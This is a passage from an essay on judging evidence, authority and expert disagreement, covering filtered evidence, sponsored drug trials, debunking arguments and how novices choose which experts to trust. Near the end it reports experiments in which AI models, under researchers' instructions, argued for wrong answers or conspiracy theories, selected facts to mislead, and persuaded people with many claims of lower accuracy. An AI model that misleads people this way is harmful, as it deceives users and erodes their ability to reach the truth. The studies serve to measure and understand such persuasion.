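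Yudkowsky admits that a listener can never ignore authority entirely. A good expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that a weaker one has missed, and a listener can't tell from the argument what its author failed to consider. Judging a single step can also take decades of experience. For these reasons he would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote a standard work on the subject, than to the same statement from himself. But when he found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books, the algebra was enough to show that Jaynes was wrong.

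A more basic objection is that the asymmetry between argument and authority comes from how the diagram is drawn. One reader complained that by rearranging a few words he could make an equally plausible case that authority screens off argument. He has a point, because sometimes the opinion comes first and the stated argument follows from it. Suppose a dermatologist who has examined thousands of moles says that one is cancerous and, when the patient asks why, mentions its uneven border. The patient can see the border too, but he would be foolish to ignore her opinion for that reason, since she also responded to much that she can't put into words. A bad explanation would hardly make her less likely to be right.

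Probability theory allows either arrangement. Which one applies depends on how the expert formed her opinion and whether the argument she gives is the one that persuaded her. Yudkowsky's arrangement fits mathematics very well but dermatology rather badly.

### Five heads

A listener who can judge every piece of evidence may still need to know about the speaker's motives, because the speaker chose which pieces to show. Filtered evidence, which someone has selected because it favours a certain conclusion, may mislead even if every item is true.

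Suppose a man at a market stall sells trick coins that land heads 70 percent of the time. A customer suspects the coin he is being offered is fair. He watches the man toss it five times, and it lands heads every time. The chance of five heads is 0.7⁵, or 16.8 percent, with a trick coin, and 0.5⁵, or 3.1 percent, with a fair one, so the likelihood ratio is about 5.4. If the customer had thought the two possibilities equally likely, he should now be about 84 percent sure it is a trick coin.

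Now suppose the man tossed the coin twenty times the night before, filmed every toss, and shows the customer only five that landed heads. The films are genuine, but a fair coin lands heads at least five times in twenty tosses 99.4 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.006, so the customer has learned practically nothing from the films.

| Tosses made, of which the customer sees five heads | Chance of at least five heads with a fair coin | Chance with a trick coin | Likelihood ratio |
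|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 percent | 16.8 percent | 5.4 |
| 8 | 36.3 percent | 80.6 percent | 2.2 |
| 10 | 62.3 percent | 95.3 percent | 1.5 |
| 20 | 99.4 percent | over 99.99 percent | 1.006 |

The seller's motive matters because the customer usually can't tell how many times the coin was tossed. Suppose the customer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the seller picked five heads from twenty tosses, and a 90 percent chance that he made only five tosses and would have shown them however they landed. The chance of seeing five heads is then about 25 percent with a trick coin and 13 percent with a fair one. The ratio falls from 5.4 to about 2, even though the seller is probably honest. This is because an honest seller with a fair coin will rarely have five heads to show, so when a customer sees five heads from a fair coin, the seller has usually picked them.

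The man's wish to sell the coin matters only because it makes hidden tosses more likely. If the customer has the complete record, he can ignore the motive, because it adds no further evidence about the coin. The record may also support the opposite conclusion. Exactly five heads in twenty tosses, for example, is about 400 times more probable with a fair coin than with a trick one.

Ruth's neighbours face the same problem if she brings laboratory reports from five kitchens, all showing too much lead. Even if the laboratory is excellent and the reports are genuine, the neighbours still need to ask her how many kitchens she tested.

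A motive can also affect what people look for. A reader of *The Genetic Fallacy* imagined a scientist who tests a drug for the company that makes it. Everyone knows that one side effect would ruin the drug's prospects, so she works hard, and honestly, to show that the drug doesn't cause it. Almost nobody thinks about other side effects. The company hides nothing, but a complete record of her experiments wouldn't help, because she never ran the ones that might have found other side effects.

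People should not heavily discount an argument backed by good evidence just because the person making it stands to make money by it. Suppose a scientist studies one side effect of a drug that her employer profits from. Her results on that side effect may be excellent, but her employer's motive is a reason to ask what else the drug might do.

### Who pays for the trial

Medical researchers have measured how results differ with who funds the research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 studies that compared industry-sponsored research on drugs and medical devices with research that had other funding. Those studies covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The sponsored research reported favourable results about 1.27 times as often (95 percent confidence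 interval 1.17 to 1.37).

A careful reader may not catch the bias by looking for faults in each trial. The journal version of the review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), reports that sponsored trials were no worse at assigning patients to treatments or following them up, and were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks do not explain the difference. They also found, in a smaller group of papers, that the written conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often.

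A ratio of 1.27 doesn't justify ignoring sponsored trials. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all new drugs work, and that independent trials give favourable results for 80 percent of the drugs that work and 20 percent of those that don't. A drug with a favourable result then has an 80 percent chance of working. Half of the independent trials come out favourable, so at 1.27 times that rate, 63.5 percent of sponsored trials would. Sponsored trials might, for example, favour 87 percent of the drugs that work and 40 percent of those that don't. A drug with a favourable result would then have a 69 percent chance of working. This is weaker evidence than an independent trial provides, but much better than none.

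The real figures may differ, because nobody knows how many of the extra favourable results are for good drugs. Companies may mostly pay for trials of drugs that already look promising, in which case some of the difference comes from good judgment about what to test.

The economist Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials that tested the same pairs of psychiatric drugs against each other but had different sponsors. Drug Discovery News reports that a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its manufacturer or marketer had sponsored the trial. One pair was the antidepressants Effexor, made by Wyeth, and Prozac. According to ScienceBlog, Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, and in one of the three with other funding. Three trials are too few to prove much, but Oostrom's 49 percent estimate draws on several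 hundred.

These trials were double-blind with random assignment, which ruled out the obvious ways to cheat. Oostrom found that the trials' observable features did not explain the gap either. Publication bias played an important part, because companies more readily published trials that went well than trials that went badly. She thinks it may help to pre-register trials, which means announcing them publicly before they start, so that readers can tell when a result is missing.

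*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that the results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92 percent), and in 80 percent of trials with mixed funding. But these are the trials that other researchers cite most, and a new treatment that works probably attracts more citations than one that fails. The 92 percent is therefore not a reliable estimate of the success rate of company trials in general.

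### Debunking arguments

A person may also discover something discreditable about how he came to hold a belief of his own. A debunking argument starts from such a discovery and concludes that the belief is unjustified, because what caused it has no connection with its truth. Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo, in *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*, set out the form, following the philosopher Guy Kahane:

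1. Some process explains why we believe X, and it would have made us believe X whether or not X is true.
2. If we learn that we would believe X whether or not it is true, we should give up the belief.
3. So we should give up our belief in X.

Their example is a virus that makes people believe sunlight is extremely dangerous. If a woman learns that she has the virus and has no other reason for her belief, she should give up the belief. Learning about the virus undermines only her justification and gives her no reason to believe that sunlight is safe. If she has also read good research on skin cancer, she can keep as much of her belief as the research supports.

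The second premise is too strong if taken literally. If somebody had secretly swapped the Moon for a perfect copy last night, people would still believe the real one was up there, but that is no reason to give up the belief. A debunking argument has to show that the process behind a belief could easily have produced a false one, and a far-fetched possibility of error isn't enough.

Klement shows that the origin of a belief can sometimes be evidence about whether it is true, usually in its favour. If a man with good eyesight believes the cat is on the mat because he saw it there in daylight from a few feet away, the cat is probably there. An origin counts against a claim only if it usually leads to false beliefs, as trusting Yudkowsky's imaginary friend would. As an example, Klement imagines mirrors arranged so that a cat under the mat appears to be on top of it. He can think of few real cases,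 though he mentions teenagers determined to believe the opposite of what their parents believe.

In another of his examples, a mathematician has just proved a surprising theorem and wonders whether she has made a mistake. She reassures herself that she is good at checking proofs, but is less reassured when a friend points out that she checked this one under great stress and pressure to publish. The friend has given her a reason to check the proof again without disputing the theorem or any step of the proof. A colleague who checks it independently can ignore her stress.

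Philosophers disagree about when learning the cause of a belief should lower a person's confidence in it. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that people who had studied at Oxford in his day generally accepted a distinction between kinds of truth that people who had studied at Harvard generally rejected. He had studied at Oxford, and he suspected that he would have rejected the distinction if he had gone to Harvard. Roger White has argued that such a case is troubling mostly because equally able people heard the arguments and came to the opposite conclusion. Their disagreement would be just as worrying if Cohen had no idea what caused it. On this view, learning that his university influenced his belief gives Cohen little additional reason to doubt it.

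Katia Vavova asks whether discovering what caused a belief gives a person good reason, independent of that belief, to think that he is mistaken. Many accidental causes give no such reason. A woman may know that Canberra is the capital of Australia only because she happened to be at school the day a teacher mentioned it. Discovering this gives her no reason for doubt, because teachers are usually right about capitals. Cohen's case is harder, because he had to ask whether Oxford was a better guide than Harvard without assuming that the answer he learned at Oxford was correct.

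White and Vavova both ask how confident a person is entitled to be. Neither suggests that a belief's cause settles whether it is true. Both would tell Cohen to go back to the arguments, so their disagreement matters less than it may seem.

The most ambitious debunking arguments apply to whole subjects. Some philosophers claim that evolution gave people their moral beliefs because those beliefs helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not they were true. Vavova replies that anyone who sets aside every moral belief no longer has any idea what is right or wrong, and so has no reason to think that evolution led people to false moral beliefs.

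Amia Srinivasan argues that sweeping debunking arguments of this kind defeat themselves. Each depends on a philosophical principle about when a belief is justified. But evolutionary history, upbringing and education also explain why a person finds that principle convincing. If such explanations discredit beliefs, they discredit his belief in the principle too. Her objection challenges the justification for the debunking argument, but it doesn't show that any moral belief is true.

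Her objection doesn't apply to narrow debunking arguments. Doctors learn about a virus by methods that the virus didn't produce, so the woman who fears sunlight can accept their explanation without that giving her a reason to doubt it. A neighbour can likewise conclude that Ruth's commission makes her warning worthless without doubting everyone who earns an income.

Giving up a debunked belief is harder than the argument suggests. Another reader of *The Genetic Fallacy* had a close friend who turned out to be a compulsive liar. He stopped trusting the friend, but he already remembered some of the friend's stories as facts and had forgotten where he heard them, so he embarrassed himself by repeating them. Yudkowsky advises people who reject a source to be very suspicious if everything they learned from it still seems right, because they have probably been collecting support for those ideas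 since they first heard them.

### How people respond to attacks on scientists

Psychologists have tested how much an attack on a scientist lowers people's belief in the scientist's claims. For *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018), Barnes, Johnston and colleagues asked 439 American college students to rate twelve scientific claims, mixed with twelve others that disguised the purpose of the study. The claims were invented or obscure, so that nobody would already have an opinion about them. In one, a Dr. Martinez at the University of Oklahoma claimed that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers.

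Each student read six of the claims alone and six with an extra sentence attacking the research, the researcher or both. The students rated every claim on a six-point scale. They were told to judge whether it was true and to disregard their opinion of the researcher. For each kind of attack, the psychologists then calculated how much the ratings differed from the average for the same claims without an attack. They repeated the experiment with 199 adults from 39 states. The table gives the sentences about Dr. Martinez as examples, with the average change across all twelve claims.

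| Type of attack | Change among students | Change among adults |
|---|---|---|
| His study had no control group | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| He fabricated some of the data in this research | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| He fabricated some of the data in an earlier paper | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| He has been a paid consultant for the powder's maker for over eight years | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| His degree is from a university with very low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
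| Many researchers in his field think he is sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

The differences among the first four attacks were not statistically significant, and neither of the last two had a reliable effect. People marked a claim down about as much for a consulting fee as for a missing control group or fabricated data. Barnes and colleagues had expected attacks on the research itself to do more damage. They point out that 91 percent of anti-vaccine websites say medicine is full of conflicts of interest, and suggest this tactic may help explain the movement's success.

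The results don't show that the participants reasoned badly. They had no data about foot powder and could rely only on Dr. Martinez's word. If the maker's payments made his word unreliable, they were right to lower their ratings. But the psychologists didn't measure how likely people would have thought the claims were without a scientist making them, so nobody can tell whether some participants went too far and counted the fee as evidence against the powder.

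More surprisingly, they ignored the attacks on his competence. A careless researcher can be wrong as easily as a biased one, so his word should also count for less. Still, the sentence about sloppiness reported only what some colleagues felt, while the one about fabrication cited a formal investigation. To show that people let a motive override an argument, an experimenter would have to give them an argument they can fully check and then reveal the motive. In a later blog post, Barnes and his co-authors asked other researchers to look for the same effect with different materials and methods.

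### How people respond to explanations of beliefs

Plunkett and colleagues ran five online experiments with American adults to test whether a scientific explanation of a belief makes people think less of it. In the first, 173 participants read about Michael, who believes a claim, such as that God exists or that germs cause some diseases. A scan shows that a certain region of his brain is active while he considers the claim. Some participants read that activity in this region usually accompanies true beliefs, some that it usually accompanies false ones, and some only that it accompanies beliefs on that subject. They then rated how Michael's confidence should change, on a scale from −3 to 3.

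On average, participants thought Michael should become more confident if the region was associated with true beliefs (1.36) and slightly less confident if it was associated with false ones (−0.40). The decrease is surprisingly small, since Michael ought to conclude that he is probably wrong. A process that usually produces false beliefs is the rare kind that Klement says would count against the claim itself. When the belief was moral, participants didn't think he should lose any confidence.

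In the third version, Michael learns only that a brain region associated with religious beliefs was active when he expressed one. Participants thought this should make him more confident (0.83), although the psychologists had expected it to leave his confidence unchanged or lower it. Some part of the brain is active whatever a person believes, so this activity is no evidence for or against God's existence.

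Plunkett and colleagues suspected that people took the activity as a sign that Michael's brain was working properly. A second experiment, with 107 participants, supported this. Participants thought he should gain confidence in his belief if the region was working normally (0.75) but not if it was working abnormally (−0.06), even though they had read that activity there had no connection with whether a belief was true. The pattern was similar in a third experiment, with 258 participants, when the explanation concerned genes, childhood or habits of thought.

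"Normal" can mean common or working as it should, so in a fourth experiment the psychologists separated the two. They told 196 participants that a pattern of brain activity made people more likely to believe in God. Whether the pattern was common or rare made no difference. Participants thought Michael should become more confident if the activity showed a brain system "doing what it evolved to do" (0.39) and less confident if it showed a defect (−0.45). The psychologists had excluded more people than they kept, mostly for failing comprehension questions, but the results were much the same with everyone included.

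Philosophers who debunk religious or moral beliefs draw the opposite conclusion from the same information. They argue that if a belief exists because it helped people's ancestors survive, it would probably exist whether or not it was true. The participants seem to have assumed that a system doing its job produces true beliefs. That assumption is usually reasonable for eyesight, though people with healthy eyes still see two equal lines as unequal in a familiar optical illusion. Nobody told the participants that this part of the brain had the job of producing true beliefs.

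In the last experiment, 539 people read that scientists had discovered a cause in the brain of either belief in God or atheism, and said how much they trusted and valued the discovery. Atheists more readily accepted explanations that made atheism look normal or belief in God look abnormal. They were more sceptical of an explanation of atheism if it involved a brain abnormality such as "mini-seizures" than if it involved normal activity, but for belief in God they were more sceptical if the activity was normal. Believers were more sceptical than atheists of all the explanations, but whether the activity was normal made no clear difference to them.

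## What can someone do who cannot judge the arguments?

G. A. Cohen could go back to the arguments because he was a professional philosopher. Most people can't do that on most technical questions. Suppose Ruth's chemist finds too much lead in water drawn from ten kitchens first thing in the morning. The water company's chemist replies that the water had stood in the pipes all night, and that the taps should have been run first. Ruth's chemist answers that people drink the first glass of the day too. Both cite studies, and the neighbour who reads them still can't tell who is right.

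In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice, his term for someone who cannot judge the arguments, can reasonably choose which expert to trust. He assumes that the novice must decide without first becoming an expert. The novice can consider five kinds of evidence, any of which can mislead him: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, appraisals such as degrees and licences, the experts' interests, and their track records.

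### Arguments and credentials

Goldman calls a statement exoteric if a novice can check it himself and esoteric if he can't. The neighbour can find out whether anyone ran the taps before filling the bottles, but not how fast lead dissolves in soft water. Most premises of a technical argument are esoteric.

The neighbour can still watch how the experts argue. If the company's chemist answers every point Ruth's chemist makes, and Ruth's chemist answers none of his, Goldman thinks this is some sign that the company's chemist knows more. But the neighbour can tell only that he answered, not whether his answers were good. Speed and polish are even weaker signs, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that a confident manner is least trustworthy where people pay well for it, as they do in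 court.

Credentials depend on the people who award them. A university gives a chemistry degree to students who have learned the methods and facts that its chemists accept, and a school of astrology can give a degree to students who have learned what its astrologers accept. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise.

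Mizrahi (2019), in *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?*, goes much further and argues that an expert's opinion doesn't make a claim significantly more likely to be true. He cites studies in which experts did no better than novices, and reasons that since novices are only guessing, the experts did no better than chance. Botting objects that doing no better than laypeople isn't the same as doing no better than chance. Mizrahi's reply works only if the laypeople know nothing about the question.

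Many questions also have far more than two possible answers. Goldman describes a patient who asks which of tens of thousands of medicines will help him. A doctor who keeps naming one that works is not guessing. Mizrahi's evidence includes Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting, which is a better reason to distrust experts' forecasts than to distrust a good mechanic.

### When experts agree

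Suppose the neighbour starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that there is too much lead, then asks several more chemists, who all say there is. Suppose also, to invent a figure, that each chemist is three times as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false. How far he should raise his estimate depends on how the chemists reached their opinions.

| Chemists who say there is too much lead | Probability if each tested the water separately | Probability if the others repeat what the first one said |
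|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 percent | 25 percent |
| 2 | 50 percent | 25 percent |
| 3 | 75 percent | 25 percent |
| 5 | about 96 percent | 25 percent |

Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If X is the guru and Y a follower, the likelihood ratio for their two opinions together is

[P(X believes it | true) / P(X believes it | false)] × [P(Y believes it | X does, true) / P(Y believes it | X does, false)]

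A blind follower agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the second fraction is 1/1 and his agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if he agrees only 80 percent of the time, as long as he is no more likely to agree when the guru is right. Likewise, hearing a rumour from four people is no better than hearing it from one if all four got it from the same source.

Experts can talk to each other and still be partly independent. If a second chemist listens to the first one's reasons, looks for objections the first one missed, and agrees only after answering them, her agreement is some evidence that the first chemist is right, because she might have caught a mistake. The test of her independence is whether she would have disagreed if the first chemist had been wrong.

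In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. One kind of follower certainly does add evidence. If a woman carefully compared several chemists before deciding to believe everything one of them said, her choice is a sign that he is reliable, and the neighbour may not have known that. In Goldman's terms, she would have been less likely to follow a chemist who makes mistakes, so the second fraction is above 1. The formula still holds, but a novice can't assume that everyone who repeats an expert's opinion is a blind follower.

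A novice usually can't assume that experts are independent, because people in the same field have often learned from the same few teachers. Goldman therefore thinks that a small group of reliable and independent experts can outweigh a larger group that follows its leaders. He would not tell a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists. But to apply this advice, the novice has to know how each group forms its opinions, and finding that out is often as hard as answering the original question.

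### Interests and track records

Interests are easier to discover. Goldman thinks a novice with nothing else to go on should trust an expert who has no reason to distort the truth over one who does. This doesn't help the neighbour much, since Ruth pays one chemist and the water company pays the other. It helps even less when a whole field has the same bias. Researchers who compete for grants may habitually exaggerate their evidence to outsiders, and a novice who asks others in the field for a second opinion is asking people with the same motive.

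Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. A novice can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people who know no astronomy can tell that she has some special knowledge. Similarly, a driver can tell that his car starts again after a mechanic has repaired it.

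This works only if people find out the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions, mostly about science and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The assistant always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong one with others. People who learned the right answer after each conversation came to follow the accurate assistant 67 percent of the time and the inaccurate one 21 percent. Without this feedback, the inaccurate assistant persuaded people 48 percent of the time and the accurate one 38 percent.

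Even after the events are over, a track record can be hard to interpret. Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, examines a case in which Yudkowsky acted as a novice choosing between experts. Yudkowsky had read economics blogs, decided which bloggers knew best, and concluded that the Bank of Japan's tight monetary policy was costing the country trillions of dollars. In 2013 a new governor loosened the policy. Yudkowsky later wrote that the economy then grew by 2.3 percent after a period of decline, and he used the episode to argue that an amateur can be right to reject a central bank's judgment.

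David Thorstad, a philosopher who often criticizes this circle of writers, cites Matthew Barnett, who looked up the official figures. Apart from the Great Recession, Japan's output had not been falling before 2013, and Barnett saw no clear change in the trend afterwards. Scott Sumner, one of the bloggers Yudkowsky had trusted, thought the new policy had helped but that "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive. Thorstad also complains that Yudkowsky relied on a newspaper article by a reporter with a BA in history. This objection is about the reporter, and it is weaker than his next one, that the article doesn't discuss total output at all.

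Anyone who accepted Yudkowsky's account of his own record without checking it would have counted Japan as a clear success. For some claims, such as a prediction of human extinction, there can be no record to check because nobody could have made such a prediction correctly before.

### Refusing to be convinced

A person who can't judge arguments may decide to stop being persuaded by them. Scott Alexander defends this choice in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), named after "learned helplessness," the psychologists' term for giving up after repeated failure.

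When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a book that rearranges ancient history, and thought it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which were so devastating that he couldn't believe he had been fooled. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals and felt silly for having doubted Velikovsky. He stopped switching sides after he read other cranks. Several were almost as convincing, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood couldn't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Since some of the arguments that had convinced him had to be wrong, he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

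He says that if someone now offers him a good argument that historians are wrong about the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind. He points out that Bayes' rule requires this. If false arguments convince him as often as true ones, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he should keep his prior.

The reasoning is sound, but he overstates the result when he refuses to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right. Someone who thought a claim was 5 percent likely before hearing an argument they can't judge should still think so afterward. Few people are completely unable to judge arguments, though. If a reader finds 90 percent of true arguments in some field convincing and 60 percent of false ones, she is 1.5 times as likely to be convinced by a true argument as by a false one, so a convincing argument should raise her confidence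 a little.

Alexander's point is also about how people act. The cleverest people he knows can't refute the argument that we are probably living in a computer simulation, yet none of them lives as if it were true. He thinks this is healthy, and that most people would come to harm if they acted on every argument they couldn't refute, because salesmen and politicians could talk them into anything. But acting on an argument sometimes takes little effort, as when a neighbour who can't tell which chemist is right runs his tap for a minute before filling a glass.

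Alexander admits that his policy of trusting the professors fails when a whole field is wrong, because it relies on credentials and agreement. *Good Calories, Bad Calories*, a book that made a strong case against the accepted view of diet, terrified him because he could not tell whether it was as wrong as *Ages in Chaos*. If everyone reasoned as he does, nobody would find the basic mistakes that experts share. He is glad that some people never learn to distrust arguments, although he suspects they are also more likely to become homeopaths or terrorists.

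One reader with scientific training thought Alexander was giving up too early. When a strange claim interests her, she looks at Wikipedia and reads one scholarly paper. If she is still unsure, she reads more papers and asks experts. Another reader answered that he knew people with science doctorates who sounded just as self-aware and thought global warming was a hoax. A third, Chris Hallquist, said that if he kept reading the replies and counter-replies about creationism, it eventually became clear who was right. Alexander replied that creationism is unusual because knowledgeable people have answered it point by point, which historians rarely do for writers like Velikovsky.

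### Do convincing arguments tend to be true?

Whether Alexander's policy is wise depends partly on how much more convincing people find true arguments than false ones. This used to be hard to test, because the people who argue for a false claim differ in many ways from those who argue against it. Researchers can now have the same AI model argue either side.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then discussed it with an AI model that argued either for or against it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. In an experiment with 814 people and OpenAI's GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. The difference in size between the two effects was well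 within what chance could produce. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of all the theories false, so the model was about as effective at misleading people as at correcting them.

When Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate information, its arguments for the theories raised belief by 4.6 points, while its arguments against them lowered belief by 11.0. This was partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. But true statements could mislead people too, because the model selected its facts, as the man at the market stall selected his films of coin tosses. In the experiment without this instruction, belief still rose by about 11 points in the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims.

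Jones and colleagues also found that assistants arguing for the right answer had little advantage over those arguing for a wrong one, except with people who were already very confident of their own answers.

Two large studies of political persuasion suggest why. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models talk to nearly 77,000 people in Britain about 707 political issues. The models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

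The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. Another model, told to make things up, made more false claims but didn't persuade more people. Probably a model that makes many claims quickly gets more of them wrong, and people are persuaded by the number of claims.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports a contest between AI and skilled human persuaders. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate to a charity.

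The models replied almost instantly, with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers restricted a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Again, the number of factual claims predicted how much people changed their views, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Listeners were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (the correlation was 0.05).

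The two studies show that people in a fast conversation rarely detect false premises, but they can't show whether people ended up closer to the truth, because these political questions have no agreed right answers. The effects also faded. Among the people who took part in the follow-up five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

These experiments mostly support Alexander when a novice has heard only one side, from a fluent advocate, but they don't show that checking is useless. In the study by Costello and colleagues, people whom the AI had drawn towards a conspiracy theory later saw it correct its false claims, and they ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. When the AI had argued against a theory, correcting its false claims did not undo the drop in belief. Arguments against the theories also produced more very large changes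 of mind. In one experiment, 16 percent of those who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it.

### Judging a whole type of belief

Checking a belief takes time, so people would like to know whether they can dismiss some beliefs without checking. Philosophers have debated this mostly for conspiracy theories. In 2010 Joel Buenting and Jason Taylor named the two main positions. Generalists think people can judge whether believing conspiracy theories is rational without examining particular ones, while particularists think people have to judge each theory on its own evidence.

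The particularist M R. X. Dentith defines a conspiracy theory as any explanation of an event that gives a conspiracy as an important cause. On this definition, the official account of the 11 September attacks is a conspiracy theory, because nineteen hijackers and their backers planned the attacks in secret. So is the accepted account of Watergate, in which President Nixon and his aides covered up their side's part in a burglary. Nobody can sensibly reject every conspiracy theory in this sense.

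Most people who dismiss conspiracy theories mean something narrower. Costello and colleagues defined them as theories about a secret plot that is of public interest but not public knowledge, and a fact-check of the theories people named rated only 2 percent of them true. A generalist could use this figure as a prior, with some caution, because an AI system did the checking and because the definition lowers the figure by excluding theories once everyone knows they are true. For example, the claim that Nixon's White House was hiding something would have counted in the summer of 1972 but wouldn't now.

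Strong evidence can make a theory probable even if its prior is only 2 percent. If someone produces a document that is 50 times as likely to exist if the theory is true as if it is false, the odds go from 2:98 to 100:98, slightly better than even. A generalist who refuses to look at the document because such theories are usually false is treating his prior as a conclusion. But a particularist who can't judge the document is no better off, since he too knows only what type of theory it is.

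Some reasons for doubt apply to many conspiracy theories but not all. In 1999 the philosopher Brian Keeley pointed out that when no evidence of a plot turns up, its believers often have to suppose that more and more people are hiding it. To believe that NASA faked the Moon landings, a person has to distrust thousands of engineers, as well as the Soviet scientists who had a strong motive to expose a fraud. This is a strong objection to that theory, but a very weak one to a theory that five men carried out a burglary.

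Quassim Cassam imagines a man named Oliver, who has spent years studying the 11 September attacks and thinks that explosives brought down the twin towers. Oliver can give reasons, but Cassam doesn't think they explain his belief, since plenty of people have seen the same material and the answers to it without agreeing with him. Cassam attributes the belief to intellectual vices, which are habits of thought such as gullibility, carelessness and closed-mindedness.

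Critics complain that Cassam assumes the theory is false and then explains why Oliver believes it, a pattern Lewis called Bulverism. The complaint is unfair in Oliver's case, because engineers have investigated the collapse and Cassam can cite their work. But his method wouldn't help anyone judge a theory that nobody has investigated. A careless man who hated Nixon might have believed in the Watergate cover-up from the first day, and he would have been right. Vices are also hard to recognize before the facts are known. A person who sticks to a theory for years against expert opinion can look closed-minded or admirably persistent, depending on whether the theory turns out to be true.

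### One claim, two classes

Generalists estimate how likely a new claim is to be true by choosing a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases. Every claim belongs to many such classes. Suppose, as before, that one in ten streets as old as Ruth's has too much lead in its water. Suppose also that the company replaced the pipes in her street in the 1990s, and that only one in a hundred streets with new pipes has too much lead. The neighbour's cheap kit then gives a positive result, which has a likelihood ratio of 8.

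| Reference class | Prior | Probability after the positive test |
|---|---|---|
| Old streets | 10 percent | about 47 percent |
| Streets with new pipes | 1 percent | about 7 percent |

Both priors are accurate for their own class. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. Here that class is old streets with new pipes, but if the company has tested only three of those, the neighbour has no reliable figure. The choice of prior matters less as the evidence gets stronger. If a test had a likelihood ratio of 1,000, he would reach a probability of 99 percent from one prior and 91 percent from the other.

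There are rarely statistics for any class that an unusual claim might belong to, so people choose the class that seems natural to them, and they often disagree about which one that is. Thorstad's main example is an essay by Robin Hanson about UFOs. Hanson notes more than 100,000 reported sightings since 1940. He guesses that at least a thousand of them are hard to explain and seem to show machines far beyond anything known on Earth. He considers four explanations: mistakes, lies and hoaxes, secret groups on Earth, and secret groups from elsewhere. He feels forced to put substantial weight on the last two.

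Thorstad puts the UFO sightings in the same class as reports of ghosts, witches and Bigfoot, which most people explain as honest mistakes. He complains that Hanson gives no real argument against explaining the sightings this way. Hanson says only that the mistakes would have to be close to gross incompetence, and suggests that readers who can't see this should "pay more attention." He also says he has looked at the best evidence for ghosts and found it much worse. If so, that would be a good reason to treat UFOs differently, but he doesn't show readers the comparison. Honest mistakes could also produce many impressive cases. If one mistaken report in a hundred happened to look that convincing, 100,000 mistaken reports would include a thousand convincing ones.

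Thorstad applies Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. A claim with a prior of one in a million, for example, needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a million to reach even odds. The maxim is correct if "extraordinary" means very improbable given what is already known. But Thorstad introduces the claims he criticizes as ones that "most observers regard as extraordinary," and a claim can seem bizarre to most people yet have strong evidence behind it, as quantum physics does.

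Thorstad applies the maxim to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many of them believe that humanity faces a very high risk of extinction or a similar disaster, and some expect AI to bring enormous economic growth. He asks for extraordinary evidence for these beliefs. How much evidence they need depends on the prior, which depends on the reference class. A critic who compares warnings about AI with religious prophecies of the end of the world will start with a much lower prior than an engineer who compares them with warnings about other untested machines. Hanson's essay on UFOs and Yudkowsky's remarks about Japan are reasons to give less weight to the two men's unsupported claims about AI, but they don't settle which comparison is better.

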